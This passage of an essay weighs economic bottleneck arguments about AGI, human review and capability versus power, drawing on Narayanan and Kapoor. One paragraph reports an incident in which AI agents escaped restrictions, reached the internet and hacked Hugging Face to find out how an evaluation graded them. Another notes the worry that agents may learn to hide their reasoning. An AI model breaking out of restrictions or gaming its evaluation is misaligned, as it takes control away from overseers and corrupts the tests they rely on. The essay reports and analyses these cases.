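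Gains to individual workers may take longer to show up in profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Of those who used AI at work, 80 per cent said it had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent of all respondents said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. Over the same period, the share of large organisations expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent.

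These answers fit both Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption and the bottleneck account, because a firm may gain little from faster reports if nobody has time to read them. But profit is a poor measure of either. If every accountancy firm halves its costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers and leave profits unchanged. Spending on AI also reduces profit. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs had limited their use of AI.

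### When a process needs nobody

Suppose a company employs 200 lawyers to approve contracts that AI drafts instantly, and each approval takes an hour. The company can't complete more than 200 contracts an hour, however many computers it buys. If AI learns to approve contracts as well, the company can double its output by doubling its computers. The number of computers now limits its output, and it can buy computers faster than it can train lawyers.

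The same distinction appears in Demirer and colleagues' model. While a stage still needs human review, output depends on the reviewers' time, because Demirer and colleagues assume that unreviewed AI work is useless. Once review is unnecessary, the gain from automating the stage has no upper limit in principle, though in practice the price of electricity and chips would limit it. Moving from 99 to 100 per cent can therefore matter much more than moving from 98 to 99.

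Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about jobs would also be weaker once AI matches people at every cognitive task. They reason that people will move to tasks that AI can't yet do, as they have in the past, but an office worker who lost a desk job would no longer be able to find another that AI couldn't do. Some people would still have work, because customers may want a human teacher or priest, AI may be too expensive to use for everything, and AGI on this definition doesn't have to do physical jobs.

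In July 2026, Narayanan repeated in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expected jobs to change radically. He added that the normal-technology framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself recursively. If the last human advantage is also the last obstacle to automating AI research, then AGI and the discontinuity could arrive together.

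Others expect a much faster transformation. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the view that superintelligence, unlike electricity, would change the world very soon after it arrived, perhaps by fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. According to the bottleneck formula, this tenfold speed-up could happen while people still did 9 per cent of the work, if AI did the other 91 per cent 100 times as fast as people do.

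Research involves much more than thinking. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with four spent on cognitive tasks and six on waiting to see how patients respond. If AGI does the cognitive tasks 100 times as fast, development still takes just over six years. Running more trials at once would produce more drugs but wouldn't make patients respond sooner. AGI could therefore remove every human bottleneck in research without even doubling its speed.

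People can also be bottlenecks as customers. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The apps may have been poor or hard to find, and the data can't show which. If the problem is that people have limited time for apps, an AGI that makes a thousand times as many apps will hardly change total use.

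Completing the set should therefore matter most where people want much more of something and every step in producing it is both necessary and cognitive. Mathematics fits this description well. Building houses doesn't, because an AGI without a body could draw the plans in seconds but couldn't lay the bricks.

### Capability and power

Even a system that could do every task might not have permission to. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what its surroundings let it do. They complain that people often conflate the two. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" partly by abilities such as proving theorems and partly by actions such as ordering materials and directing experiments. A model can gain those abilities through training, but somebody has to let it take those actions. A bank could use a system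 that judges loans better than any employee and still require a person to sign each one.

If people do keep this control, AI gaining its last missing ability changes less than the bottleneck formula suggests. A person still approves the loan, although the system no longer needs one to. But by the same formula, keeping that person slows the work. Suppose human approval takes up 1 per cent of the original work. When AI is 10 times as fast as people at the rest, a bank that keeps the approvals works 9.2 times as fast as before, and a rival that drops them works 10 times as fast. When AI is 1,000 times as fast, the figures are 91 and 1,000. The bank that keeps human control falls further behind as AI improves, so the pressure to give it up grows.

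Narayanan and Kapoor answer that firms have strong business reasons not to use AI without proper oversight, and that regulation can add to them. They say this has worked for self-driving cars. It should work wherever failures are obvious and the firm pays for them, as it does after a crash. Their argument is less reassuring where the harm falls on other people or takes years to appear. The software company that He and colleagues studied could have kept human review at 89 per cent by accepting fewer changes, but it had set a target for accepting more.

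Withholding power from AI also requires restrictions that work. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes several cases from 2026 in which restrictions failed. In one, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. These cases make it harder to assume that people decide how much power a capable system has. But they also support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AGI is not the threshold to watch, because the agents got out of control without matching people at everything.

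In September, Kapoor and Narayanan published a view of the incidents that they present as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They report that AI safety researchers have mostly seen the incidents as a crisis for alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. On that view, alignment will get harder as agents learn to hide their reasoning.

People can also choose to give AI power for bad purposes. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that attackers don't have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. Their argument about jobs therefore doesn't apply to misuse, where the outcome depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. They prefer strengthening society's defences to keeping dangerous models out of everyone's reach, which they think would be hard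 to enforce. Building a nuclear weapon takes enriched uranium, but AI requires no equivalent material, and foreign rivals can match the leading models within months.

The bottleneck argument also applies to attacks. Suppose an attack requires ten skills, AI supplies nine of them, and only 1,000 people in a country have the tenth. Once AI learns the tenth, anyone who can use the model can attempt the attack. The last skill matters more than the nine before it, and AI may learn it years before AGI arrives.
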